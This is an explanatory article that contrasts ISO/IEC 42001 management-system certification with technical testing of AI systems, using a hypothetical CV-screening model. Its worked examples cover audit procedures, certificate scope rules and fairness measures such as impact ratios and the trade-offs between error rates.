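# What management-system certification and technical assurance each cover for AI systems

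## What is being checked: the organisation or the AI system

People who buy or regulate AI systems, or are affected by their decisions, can seldom examine those systems themselves, so they rely on someone else's check. An auditor can check how a company runs its AI work, including who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks and which records they keep. The main standard for such audits is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. An assessor can instead take one AI system and measure how it behaves. Either check can produce an official-looking document, and a buyer can easily mistake one document for the other.

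A hypothetical company sells a CV-screening model to employers. The model scores each applicant's CV, and the employer invites the highest scorers to interview. The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an independent certification body. An employer about to buy a licence asks whether the model treats women fairly, and the sales team sends the certificate.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show whether a company's hiring model selects men and women at similar rates. The company could hold the same certificate whether the model would put forward 30 per cent of the men who apply and 18 per cent of the women, or 30 per cent of both. The standard contains requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures, records and reviews by which an organisation directs its AI work. It sets no minimum for how evenly a model must select. An auditor who found that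 the company had skipped a fairness test required by its own procedures could record a nonconformity, which is a finding that the company does not meet a requirement of the standard, but the auditor would not run the test.

According to ISO/IEC (2015), the standard for bodies that certify management systems, certification demonstrates that a management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and has been put into effect. The organisation sets the policy and objectives itself. If the CV-screening company has set itself the objective of reviewing outcomes for women every quarter, a good audit gives the employer reason to believe that the reviews take place, but it doesn't give the employer a figure for those outcomes.

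The same distinction applies to ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management systems in general. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint notice from ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF, then the world association of the bodies that supervise certifiers), explains that the standard defines requirements for an organisation's management system, "not for its products". But it also says customers should be able to expect a certified organisation to supply products that consistently, though not every time, meet their requirements and the law's. On food safety management, IAF and ISO add that a certified producer may still have to recall food.

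The certificate has some bearing on the employer's question, because a company that works in an orderly way is presumably less likely to ship an untested model. But the employer asked about the model, and the certificate supports only an inference about it from how the company works.

### The parts of a conformity assessment

Both checks are forms of conformity assessment, which means showing that something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), a draft guide for people who design such checks for AI systems, reproduces the official definitions. Every assessment has an object, a set of requirements, evidence, a decision and a statement, and the employer and the sales team disagree about nearly all of them.

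The object of assessment is the thing the requirements apply to. It can be a product, a process, a service, a dataset, a design, a claim, a person or an organisation. The certificate is based on an assessment of the company's management system, but the employer is asking about the model, or strictly, one version of it used on one kind of applicant.

A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", in detail or in general terms. "Treats women fairly" is not enough on its own. Somebody has to write down what counts as fair, for example that the model must select women at no less than a certain fraction of the rate at which it selects men, over a named set of CVs. ISO/IEC accepts that its guide will probably leave out any property that nobody can describe in a measurable and assessable way, because nobody could assess conformity with it.

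Assessors gather evidence by sampling, testing, auditing or inspecting. The auditor of a management system reads policies, interviews staff and samples records, while a tester runs the model. The auditor can also ask to see the report of a fairness test, but reads it mainly as evidence that the company did what it had planned.

Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether it shows that the object meets the requirements. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, notes in its definitions that the answer can be no. If the answer is yes, the assessor issues a statement, such as a certificate.

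A buyer can see from the details of the statement whether the assessor checked the organisation or the AI system. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of training slides from an American accreditation body, says that a management-system certificate must identify the client and its location, the dates, the standard, the certification body, and the scope by type of activity, product and service. The scope line on the CV-screening company's certificate might well read "development and supply of CV-screening software". Those words describe the activities the management system covers, although even a careful reader could take them to mean that the software itself is certified. For a statement about an AI system, the ISO/IEC draft suggests giving the system's name and unique identifier, its intended users and uses, the uses it is not meant for and, where relevant, geographical or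 demographic limits. An employer could then check whether the statement covered the version on offer and the applicants in question. An assurance of conformity does not, however, create a legal guarantee by itself.

### Who assesses, and who vouches for the assessor

Who does the checking is a separate question from what they check. In a first-party assessment, the company that makes or supplies the object assesses it. In a second-party assessment, the assessor is someone with a direct interest in the object, such as the employer trying the model on last year's applicants. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both. All three kinds can apply to a management system or to a model. For example, the CV-screening company can audit its own procedures, and an outside laboratory can test its software.

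In the official vocabulary, the statement issued at the end of an assessment is called a declaration if it comes from a first party and a certification if it comes from a third party. There is no corresponding term for a second party's statement.

People do not always follow this usage. IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) objects to companies "certifying" their own conformity to ISO 9001, but AI researchers still use the term. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt, assessed and improved a model that recognises emotions in faces. In the official vocabulary, a statement based on that work would be a declaration. The work was also a thorough technical examination, so a first-party assessment need not be shallow, although it lacks independence.

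Accreditation is formal recognition by a national body that a certification body or laboratory is competent and impartial. For certifiers of management systems, IAF (2021) describes it as an independent evaluation against ISO/IEC 17021-1. An accreditation body therefore assesses the CV-screening company's certifier rather than the company itself. ISO writes the standards but leaves auditing and certification to others.

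Certifiers in the ordinary voluntary market do not have to be accredited. IAF called certificates from unaccredited bodies "of questionable value", which is fair advice to a buyer, though IAF's own members were the accreditation bodies. (Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation has done the work of IAF and its sister body for laboratories, ILAC, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.) An employer should also check which activities the accreditation covers, because accreditation to certify management systems does not show that a body can test a model.

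Buyers have long confused these terms. In a notice from ILAC (2009), accredited laboratories reported that customers kept asking them for ISO 9001 certification when they needed a laboratory accredited for testing. The employer in the example is less at fault, because it asked the right question but received a document that didn't answer it.

### The standards for assessors

Each kind of assessor works to its own standard in the ISO/IEC 17000 series.

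| Standard | Who works to it | What that assessor could do for the CV-screening company |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit how the company runs its AI work and issue the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Certify a named version of the model against published requirements |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Run the model on a set of CVs and report the selection rates of women and men |
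| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the model's design and set-up and judge whether they meet the requirements |

A laboratory typically produces measurements. An inspector may rely more on professional judgement, which suits requirements that can't be expressed as a number. A product certifier uses such evidence to decide whether to issue a certificate, and if it gathers the evidence itself, it must follow the standard for that kind of work. ANAB, an American accreditation body, tells product certifiers to decide which of the other three standards applies to each evaluation activity, and to use the "best fit" where none was written for the purpose. Product certification can therefore include an audit of the maker's management system.

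ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. The CEN-CENELEC technical report identifies ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, as the preferred standard for independent assessment of systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk.

### The rule on certification marks

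ISO/IEC 17021-1 also limits how clients may advertise a management-system certificate. The certification body must forbid them to put its mark on a product or its packaging, or to use the mark in any other way that people might take to mean the product conforms. Clients may not put the mark on laboratory test reports or inspection reports either. BSI's *Management System Standard Certification*, one certifier's instructions to its clients, allows the mark on websites, vehicles and business cards but not on products.

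Clients may print a statement on packaging that names the company, the type of management system, the standard and the certification body, so long as it does not imply that the product, process or service is certified. European Accreditation's *Question 33.10 Product References Primary Packaging* (2017) applies this to tomato cans and milk bottles, which may not carry the mark but may carry a statement that refers to the management system. The statement must also identify the exact certification body. Under European Accreditation's *Question 47.2 ISO 17021-1 clause 8.3.1* (2024), the name of an international group with several certification bodies is not enough.

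A CV-screening model has a login page and a results screen rather than physical packaging, but the rule still applies to it. The certifier's contract must prohibit each client from making misleading statements about its certification in any medium, including websites and brochures, and from implying that the certifier has certified a product or service. On that reading, the company may write "we run an AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001", followed by the certifier's name, but not "ISO 42001-certified CV screening". A badge beside each applicant's score would very probably break the rule. A mark at the foot of the software's own web page is harder to classify, because the page both promotes the company and describes the product.

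The sales team's email could be a problem too. The contract must also forbid the client from using the certificate misleadingly, and sending it in answer to a question about how the model treats women comes close to that. The certification body must act on misuse. IAS lists options ranging from requesting a correction, to suspending or withdrawing the certificate and publishing the offence, to taking legal action.

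### What an assessor measures in the system

Answering the employer requires technical assurance, which is evidence about a particular AI system or dataset, obtained by measuring it against stated criteria. For fairness, the assessor compares the model's results for different groups, for instance using the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. In the example, the women's ratio is 0.6 (18 per cent divided by 30 per cent). For representativeness, the assessor compares the people and conditions in a dataset with those the system will meet in use. For robustness, the assessor changes the inputs or conditions, such as the layout of a CV, and measures how well the system maintains its performance.

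Technical assessment can reveal problems that documents do not. When Autischer and colleagues first assessed their emotion-recognition model, they found too little information about race and age in the training and test data to judge its fairness. They adapted datasets that included this information, rebuilt the model using them and assessed it again. Testing also revealed reliability problems that they thought a document review alone could have missed.

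However, they examined only two of the six dimensions in their assessment catalogue, and a technical result covers only the properties chosen for measurement. The ISO/IEC draft lists 25 candidate properties of an AI system, from accuracy to verifiability. Its drafters expect any one scheme to pick a small number, after commenters said that assessing them all would be close to impossible. A good impact ratio for the CV-screening model would not show the employer how the model handles a CV with an unusual layout.

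Opinion divides three ways on what a buyer or regulator should ask for, and even the people drafting the ISO/IEC guide disagreed about how much weight a management-system certificate should carry. The first position is to certify the organisation, because a model changes often and only a well-run company will keep finding and correcting the model's faults. The second is to test the system, because the model affects applicants directly, and a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still sell a model that selects too few women. The third is to require both, because a test shows how one version behaved on one set of data, and the employer also needs some reason to trust the company with the next version.

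## The case for certifying the organisation: what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines

The case for certifying the organisation starts with how often AI systems change. If the CV-screening company releases a retrained model every week, it will release about 156 versions during the three years an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts. A laboratory that tested the version on sale in January would have examined only one of them. If the company also sells a model that ranks employees for promotion, a buyer of both would need a separate report for each model, and a new one after every significant change. People who favour certification therefore want an auditor to check the routine the company follows before each release, because that routine carries over from one version to the next.

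The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, published as ISO's *Information technology* (2023), makes a version of this argument. It says that some AI systems keep learning and so change their behaviour during use, and that organisations need to take special care to keep using them responsibly. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a brochure from the firm's Swiss certification body, similarly describes certification as an ongoing commitment, "not a one-time event". Companies that have turned to the standard also compare it favourably with legislation. CEPA, a policy research institute, quotes Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London AI video company, as saying that "rigid, prescriptive regimes like the EU AI Act struggle to keep pace" with the technology.

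Supporters also expect a management system to catch faults that nobody thought to test for. For example, an employer might complain that the model gives low scores to applicants with foreign qualifications. A tester working from a fixed list of properties would have missed this because no test on the list compared those applicants with others. A company with a working management system would log the complaint, look for the cause, change the model and add the comparison to its routine tests.

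There is no agreed test for some changes to an AI system. The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it, and that for now companies have to rely on documentation and continuous monitoring. An auditor can check both the documentation and the monitoring.

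ISO sells the standard, certifiers sell audits, and certified firms use their certificates to win customers, so their statements are good evidence of what they expect from certification, but not of what it achieves.

### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products or services involving AI. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their numbering and much of their wording with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard.

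| Clause | What the organisation must do | What the CV-screening company might show |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Work out its role, who has a stake in its AI and what they require, and set the scope | A list of interested parties that includes employers, applicants and regulators |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities | A policy approved by the chief executive, and a named person in charge of model risk |
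| 6. Planning | Set risk criteria, assess and treat risks, assess impacts on people, set objectives | A risk register, an impact assessment and a target for the women's impact ratio |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and control documents | Training records for the data scientists |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat the assessments | A new impact assessment made before a launch in another country |
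| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, run internal audits and hold management reviews | Quarterly reports on outcomes for women, with minutes of the meeting that discussed them |
| 10. Improvement | Correct nonconformities and deal with their causes | A log that connects a missed test to a change in the release procedure |

*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a method for getting more information out of these audits, divides the seven clauses into 159 questions, one for each obligation an auditor can assess separately.

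Clause 6 has the most bearing on how the company's model treats applicants. It begins with the company's own risk criteria. ISO's *Information technology*, the edition that the European standards body CEN approved without changes in March 2026, requires an organisation to set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. (This is not the European standard on quality management for the AI Act, which is EN 18286.)

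The company must then identify its AI risks and assess how each would affect the company, individuals and society if it occurred. Where applicable, it also estimates how likely each risk is. It gives each risk a level, compares the levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. The process must be consistent enough for the company to compare one year's assessment with the next.

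One risk is that the model selects too few women. The company might judge this likely, because the model learned from past hiring decisions, and serious, because applicants could lose interviews. If the company's criteria do not allow that much risk, it must choose controls to reduce it, such as a fairness test before each release. Designated managers must then approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

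A separate AI system impact assessment concentrates on people outside the company. The company must assess how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, given the technical and social setting and the jurisdictions involved. For example, an employer could foreseeably misuse the CV-screening model to reject people automatically, when the company built it to help a recruiter decide whom to interview. The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, but it decides which outsiders may see the result.

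The company records these decisions in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. It has to compare its choices with the reference list in Annex A of the standard so that it doesn't overlook a control it needs. But it may leave out a control, for the whole organisation or for one AI system, if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no external rule requires it. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore operate different sets of controls.

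### The controls on impacts, testing and data

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) and other sources count 38 controls in Annex A, grouped under nine objectives. The objectives cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control.

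The controls on impact assessment add detail to clause 6. The company needs a set process for assessing impacts on individuals, groups and society. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the company must also carry out and document the assessments. An auditor would expect the CV-screening company's assessment to cover applicants, because the scores affect them. An assessment that covered only the risk to the company's reputation would not be enough.

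The control on verification and validation is the most relevant to the employer's question. Verification checks whether a system meets its specified requirements, and validation checks whether it meets the requirements of its intended use. A CV-screening model could pass verification by scoring every file within two seconds, as specified, but fail validation because its scores don't help recruiters find suitable people. The control requires the company to define and document its verification and validation measures and to specify criteria for using them. The company could include an impact ratio or another measure of fairness, but the control doesn't set a value that the result must reach.

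The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Data Considerations and How ISO 42001 and ISO 9001 Can Help* reproduces four of the controls on data. The control on acquisition requires the company to record how it selected and obtained its data, for example whether CVs came from clients, a recruitment agency or a public website. The control on provenance requires a process for recording where data came from throughout the life of the data and the system. If an agency later withdraws permission to use its CVs, the company should be able to find out which versions of the model were trained on them. The control on preparation requires the company to document its data preparation methods and how it chooses them. These choices can affect fairness. For example, a company that discards CVs with employment gaps as incomplete will probably discard more women than men.

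The control on data quality is stricter than the other three. The company must define its requirements for data quality and ensure that the data it uses meet them. If it requires at least 40 per cent of the training CVs to come from women and the actual share is 25 per cent, it fails the control. However, the standard defines data quality as meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", so a company with no rule about the share of women would not fail on that ground, although an auditor could still ask why its risk assessment had not led to one.

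### From scope to certificate

The company first decides what the certificate will cover. AIQI Consortium notes that the "organisation" in ISO/IEC 42001 can be a single department of a larger organisation, so the CV-screening company could include its development team and leave out the consultants who set the model up for each employer. It also thinks a new company may be able to get certified before it is fully operational, if it can show evidence of suitable policies, procedures and governance. A certified company may therefore not have a long record of running its AI well.

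The certification body then works out how much time the audit needs. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for these certifiers, contains rules for this. NSAI, the Irish national standards body, says it starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and applies percentage adjustments for factors such as a regulated sector, complex systems, sensitive uses and reliance on third parties. Screening job applicants is a sensitive use, so the company should expect some extra time.

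Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives starting figures, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006.

| People in AI-related roles | Auditor days, AI producer | Auditor days, AI developer or provider | Auditor days, several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

If the CV-screening company has 20 people working on AI and counts as a producer, handling everything from design to deployment, its audit time would start at seven days. Audit time rises much more slowly than staff numbers. A producer with 126 people has at least twelve times as many as one with ten, but its auditors get only 2.6 times as many days. Because the starting figure depends on the number of people rather than models, a 20-person producer starts at seven days whether it maintains one model or fifteen, and only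 the adjustments can make the audit times differ.

In stage 1, the auditor reviews the company's documents and its readiness for the full audit. This takes one or two days, according to *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article from the American certification body Schellman. The auditor would read the CV-screening company's policy, risk assessment, impact assessment and statement of applicability, and might point out that the impact assessment ignores applicants with disabilities. The company could then fill the gap before stage 2.

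Stage 2 examines whether the company does what its documents describe. It typically takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope, according to Sigman. Auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence, and KPMG's auditors also check the technical environment to see whether controls are working. At the CV-screening company, a data scientist might show the auditor that the release software blocks a version with no fairness report.

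Auditors can't read everything, so they sample. Suppose the company released 52 versions last year and skipped the fairness test on four of them. An auditor who picked five releases at random would miss all four about two times in three. Auditors may instead choose the releases that look riskiest, and they also read the company's internal audits, which should already have found the gaps. Even so, a company that skipped some tests can get a clean report.

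Auditors grade each unmet requirement as a major or minor nonconformity. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and otherwise it is minor. One skipped fairness test in an orderly set of records would probably be minor. If nobody had run the test since the spring, or if the company had no impact assessment, the auditor would have good reason to grade the nonconformity as major. Surve and colleagues similarly treat an unmet requirement as more serious if the problem affects the whole system or could cause serious harm. Their scale also includes an "opportunity for improvement", for cases where the company meets the requirement but could do better.

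The company must correct major nonconformities and their causes before it can be certified. The certifier can accept a plan for correcting minor ones. People other than the auditors then review the file and decide whether to certify.

The certificate is valid for three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in the second and third years. Sigman explains that these audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls, and renewal requires a full audit. This timetable slightly weakens the argument from weekly releases, because outside auditors will visit the CV-screening company three times while it puts out about 156 versions. Between visits, a buyer depends on the company's own staff to keep up the routine.

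### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds about auditors

An auditor of AI management systems has to recognise a poor impact assessment, or a validation plan that leaves out the important cases. No international standard set out what such auditors should know about AI until July 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), was published. It requires each auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, 24 hours of relevant training, and earlier experience of auditing management systems.

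The audit team as a whole must know about bias, data quality and impact assessment, and about the kind of AI that the client uses, which for the CV-screening company would include language processing. When the team finds signs of an incident that seriously harmed people, it must also be able to trace them back to the part of the management system that failed. If the model had rejected hundreds of qualified women, the auditors would look for a missing test, an ignored warning or a manager who accepted the risk.

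The required year of AI-related work is enough for someone to ask sensible questions about a fairness test, but it doesn't make them an expert in testing. Team leaders should have gained experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, experience of three information security audits can replace that AI experience. A certificate from 2026 doesn't show employers which kind of experience the leader had.

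ISO/IEC 42006 also restricts consulting for certification clients and has rules for records that a client wants to keep confidential.

### The audit of fairness, data and robustness

An auditor uses the standard's clauses, the controls in the statement of applicability and the company's own procedures to decide what to ask for, because the standard has no checklist of records for a hiring model. For the CV-screening company, the requests might look like this.

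| Subject | Records the auditor asks for | What would be a nonconformity | What the auditor does not measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The impact assessment for applicants, the chosen measure and threshold, test reports for a sample of releases, and approvals of exceptions | The procedure requires a test before every release and the March release has none | The rates at which the model selects women and men |
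| Data | Requirements for data quality, records of where the CVs came from, and the methods used to clean them | A batch of 8,000 CVs has no record of its source, or the data miss the company's own requirements | Whether the CVs resemble those of the people who apply to a particular employer |
| Robustness | The validation plan, its results, monitoring logs and reports of incidents | The plan calls for a trial with scanned CVs and nobody carried it out | How much a score changes when the same CV has a different layout |

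The auditor may well see numbers for everything in the last column, because the company's own test reports should contain some. If a report gives the women's impact ratio as 0.6, the auditor can check whether the right person produced the figure, whether it belongs to the version on sale, and whether the company acted on it as its procedure requires. An alert auditor may also notice that the company tested only 40 CVs and ask how that fits its validation criteria. But the auditor does not rerun the model to check whether 0.6 is correct.

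Certifiers treat certification and technical model validation as separate work. KPMG lists them as different services and, for validation, uses outside specialists who examine a model's internal workings or test its outputs against chosen inputs. Surve and colleagues, who write about AI in vehicles, robots and other physical systems, also say that an ISO/IEC 42001 assessment does not validate the technical security or safety of the system the company manages.

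Organisations can also pass with widely differing practices. Surve and colleagues applied their method to an invented operator of autonomous vehicles. The operator conformed on 89.9 per cent of the points they assessed, but only 34.3 per cent of those conforming points reached their high-assurance category. The example shows how a company could meet a requirement with a procedure that exists and operates, but that nobody monitors closely or improves. Because the operator is invented, the figures don't measure how common this problem is.

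### A lenient threshold can pass

The CV-screening company decides which fairness result is good enough. Suppose its procedure allows a release whenever the women's impact ratio is at least 0.5, and the current version has a ratio of 0.6. The company ran the test on time, and a manager signed the report. If the company has also documented its reasons for choosing 0.5 and its managers have accepted the remaining risk, the auditor may have no nonconformity to record.

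Suppose a competitor has set its threshold at 0.9, measures 0.88, and releases the model without the special approval its procedure requires. Its auditor would record a nonconformity, even though its model treats women and men much more evenly. Auditors check each company against its own commitments, so a buyer can't use the two audit results to rank the two models.

Supporters of the standard can reply that a company cannot choose any number it likes. It must assess how the model could affect individuals and groups, and consider the result in its risk assessment. The standard defines an "interested party" to include anyone who is affected by a decision or believes they are, which clearly covers applicants. The AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, including legal ones. Named managers must accept the remaining risk, and the matter comes up again in internal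 audits and management reviews. A company that wrote in its impact assessment that women could lose interviews, and then chose 0.5 without explanation, would have trouble defending its risk assessment to a competent auditor.

This reply is sound but limited. The requirements make it harder to choose a lenient threshold carelessly or to hide who chose it, and they create records that a regulator or court could later use. But they do not make a threshold of 0.5 a nonconformity. The company decides which requirements of interested parties it will address through the management system, and it writes the criteria for acceptable risk. Dhiman describes the standard as leaving the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. An auditor who thought 0.5 was too low would still need to find a requirement that the company had failed to meet.

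An employer can supply such a requirement. If its contract with the company requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 on an agreed set of CVs, the company has an outside commitment, and an auditor can ask how the company ensures that it meets that commitment. The employer would still need someone to run the test.

### How many certificates exist, and what they cover

There appears to be no official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. The ISO Survey, the usual source for such figures, covered 15 standards for 2024, but not this one. GlobalSTD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) reports 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 in that survey and 1,474,118 for ISO 9001.

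The available clues suggest a much smaller number for AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page advertising the certifier's services, mentions more than 100 organisations working with it to gain certification, some of which may not be certified yet. Explore Agentic, a website about AI agents, reports that the consultancy BCG announced in January 2026 that it was among the first hundred organisations certified worldwide. That claim is hard to check without a public count. However, certification has spread quickly among the largest AI companies. CEPA names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders.

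A buyer can check an individual certificate more easily than the total number of certificates. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) describes IAF CertSearch, a database where buyers can verify that a supplier holds a valid accredited certificate for any standard it includes. This check is especially worthwhile for ISO/IEC 42001. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first in the world with a certificate before the final draft of the standard was out, which left many people confused about what an accredited certificate was.

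A certificate applies only to the services in its scope. AWS obtained its certificate in November 2024 for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe, so a customer who uses a different AWS service for AI can't assume that it is covered. AWS announced that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, ended with "no findings". That is a good result for the management system, but it doesn't mean that Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, made no mistakes or was equally accurate for every accent.

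Other scopes describe activities rather than products. In April 2026 the certifier LL-C (2026) issued a certificate to Auditdata, a Danish company, covering its use of AI to support software development, operation and the continual improvement of products, and its use of AI in consulting and internal processes. The scope doesn't name any AI product, so a customer interested in a particular AI feature would have to ask whether the management system covers it.

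The Auditdata certificate also includes two items that ISO/IEC 42006 requires: a sentence explaining that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the version of the statement of applicability on which the certifier relied (version 02 of 12 March 2026). The employer in the example should ask the CV-screening company for the version named on its certificate and check whether the company adopted the controls on impact assessment, validation and data or gave reasons for excluding them. The company may decline to share the statement, since the standard requires it to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

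## The case for testing the system, and how fairness is tested

When a woman applies to an employer that uses the CV-screening model, her score largely decides whether she is invited to interview. The company's AI policy, risk register and quarterly reviews help her only if they change how the model scores people. Those who favour testing the system therefore want an assessor to measure its outputs against criteria that the company did not choose alone, so that it cannot pass by setting a lenient threshold such as 0.5.

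Data & Society, an American research institute, reads New York City's law on hiring tools this way in its submission, *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. It says employers must account for how their systems behave "toward the actual population of job seekers". In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) distinguish controls from tests more generally. Controls, such as documentation and quality procedures, establish accountability and traceability, while tests provide empirical evidence of how a system behaves. They consider the two complementary, so their paper does not support testing alone.

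*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites several scholars who think that testing a single hiring tool in isolation can mislead, because people and other software also take part in the decision. For example, a recruiter could be given a list with equal numbers of men and women and then interview mostly men. Supporters of testing can accept this and still want the model tested, because a recruiter who reads only the highest-scoring CVs never sees the women the model ranked low.

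### Five measures of the same result

Suppose the company retrains the model that had an impact ratio of 0.6, and the employer hires a laboratory to test the new version. The laboratory runs it on the CVs of 1,000 past applicants. Recruiters have already marked each applicant as qualified or unqualified for the job, without seeing the scores.

Of the 600 men, 300 are qualified. The model selects 210 of the qualified men and 30 of the unqualified men. Of the 400 women, 150 are qualified. The model selects 105 of the qualified women and 15 of the unqualified women. The laboratory can describe this result in at least five ways.

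| Measure | Formula | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Selected ÷ all applicants in the group | 240 ÷ 600 = 40% | 120 ÷ 400 = 30% |
| Impact ratio | Group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group | 40 ÷ 40 = 1 | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |
| True positive rate | Qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 210 ÷ 300 = 70% | 105 ÷ 150 = 70% |
| False positive rate | Unqualified and selected ÷ all unqualified | 30 ÷ 300 = 10% | 15 ÷ 250 = 6% |
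| Precision | Qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 210 ÷ 240 = 87.5% | 105 ÷ 120 = 87.5% |

The model selects qualified women and qualified men for interview at the same rate, and the women it selects are as likely to be qualified as the men it selects. Yet it selects 30 of every 100 women who apply and 40 of every 100 men.

Whether 0.75 is too low depends on the benchmark. The usual one in the United States is the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the EEOC has called it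 "merely a rule of thumb".

The model's ratio is below 0.8, but another 1,000 applicants would have produced a slightly different figure. To allow for this, a statistician can calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval by taking the logarithm of the ratio, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, and converting the two results back into ratios. Here the squared standard error is (1 − 0.40) ÷ 240 + (1 − 0.30) ÷ 120, or about 0.0083, and the interval runs from about 0.63 to 0.90.

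Because the interval includes 0.8, the laboratory can't tell whether the model meets the benchmark. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between women and men. If the laboratory found the same rates among 10,000 applicants, the interval would shrink to about 0.71 to 0.79, and the laboratory could say with some confidence that the model falls below the benchmark.

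### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In the test, 50 per cent of the men and 37.5 per cent of the women are qualified. These shares are the groups' base rates. When base rates differ, a model that makes mistakes can't equalise precision, true positive rates and false positive rates across the groups all at once.

The model selects 105 qualified women. Its precision is 87.5 per cent, so one in eight of the women it selects is unqualified, which makes 15. There are 250 unqualified women, so the false positive rate is 6 per cent. Among the men, the model selects 30 of the 300 unqualified applicants, or 10 per cent. The false positive rates differ because a smaller share of the women are qualified. With the same true positive rate and precision for both groups, the model therefore selects fewer unqualified women relative to the number who applied.

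Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, set out the general relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about the scores that American courts use to predict reoffending:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

The false positive rate is 1 × 1/7 × 70 per cent, or 10 per cent, for the men and 0.6 × 1/7 × 70 per cent, or 6 per cent, for the women. If two groups share the last two terms but differ in the first, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no false selections or never selects a qualified person.

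Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same chance of being qualified in every group, the average score of qualified people should be the same in every group, and the average score of unqualified people should also be the same in every group. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly. They can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

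Perfect prediction would not equalise selection rates either. A model that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50 per cent of the men and 37.5 per cent of the women. Its impact ratio would be 0.75, the same as the real model's.

### Choosing a measure

The company could raise its impact ratio in ways that few people would call an improvement. If the model selected ten more unqualified women, it would select 130 of the 400 women, and the ratio would rise to 0.81. The false positive rates would be equal at 10 per cent, but precision for women would fall to 81 per cent, and no additional qualified woman would get an interview.

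To reach equal selection rates, the model would have to select 160 women. If its precision stayed at 87.5 per cent, 140 of them would be qualified, so it would select 93 per cent of the qualified women but only 70 per cent of the qualified men. People would disagree about whether that is a fair correction for past discrimination or unfair to the men, and more data would not resolve the disagreement.

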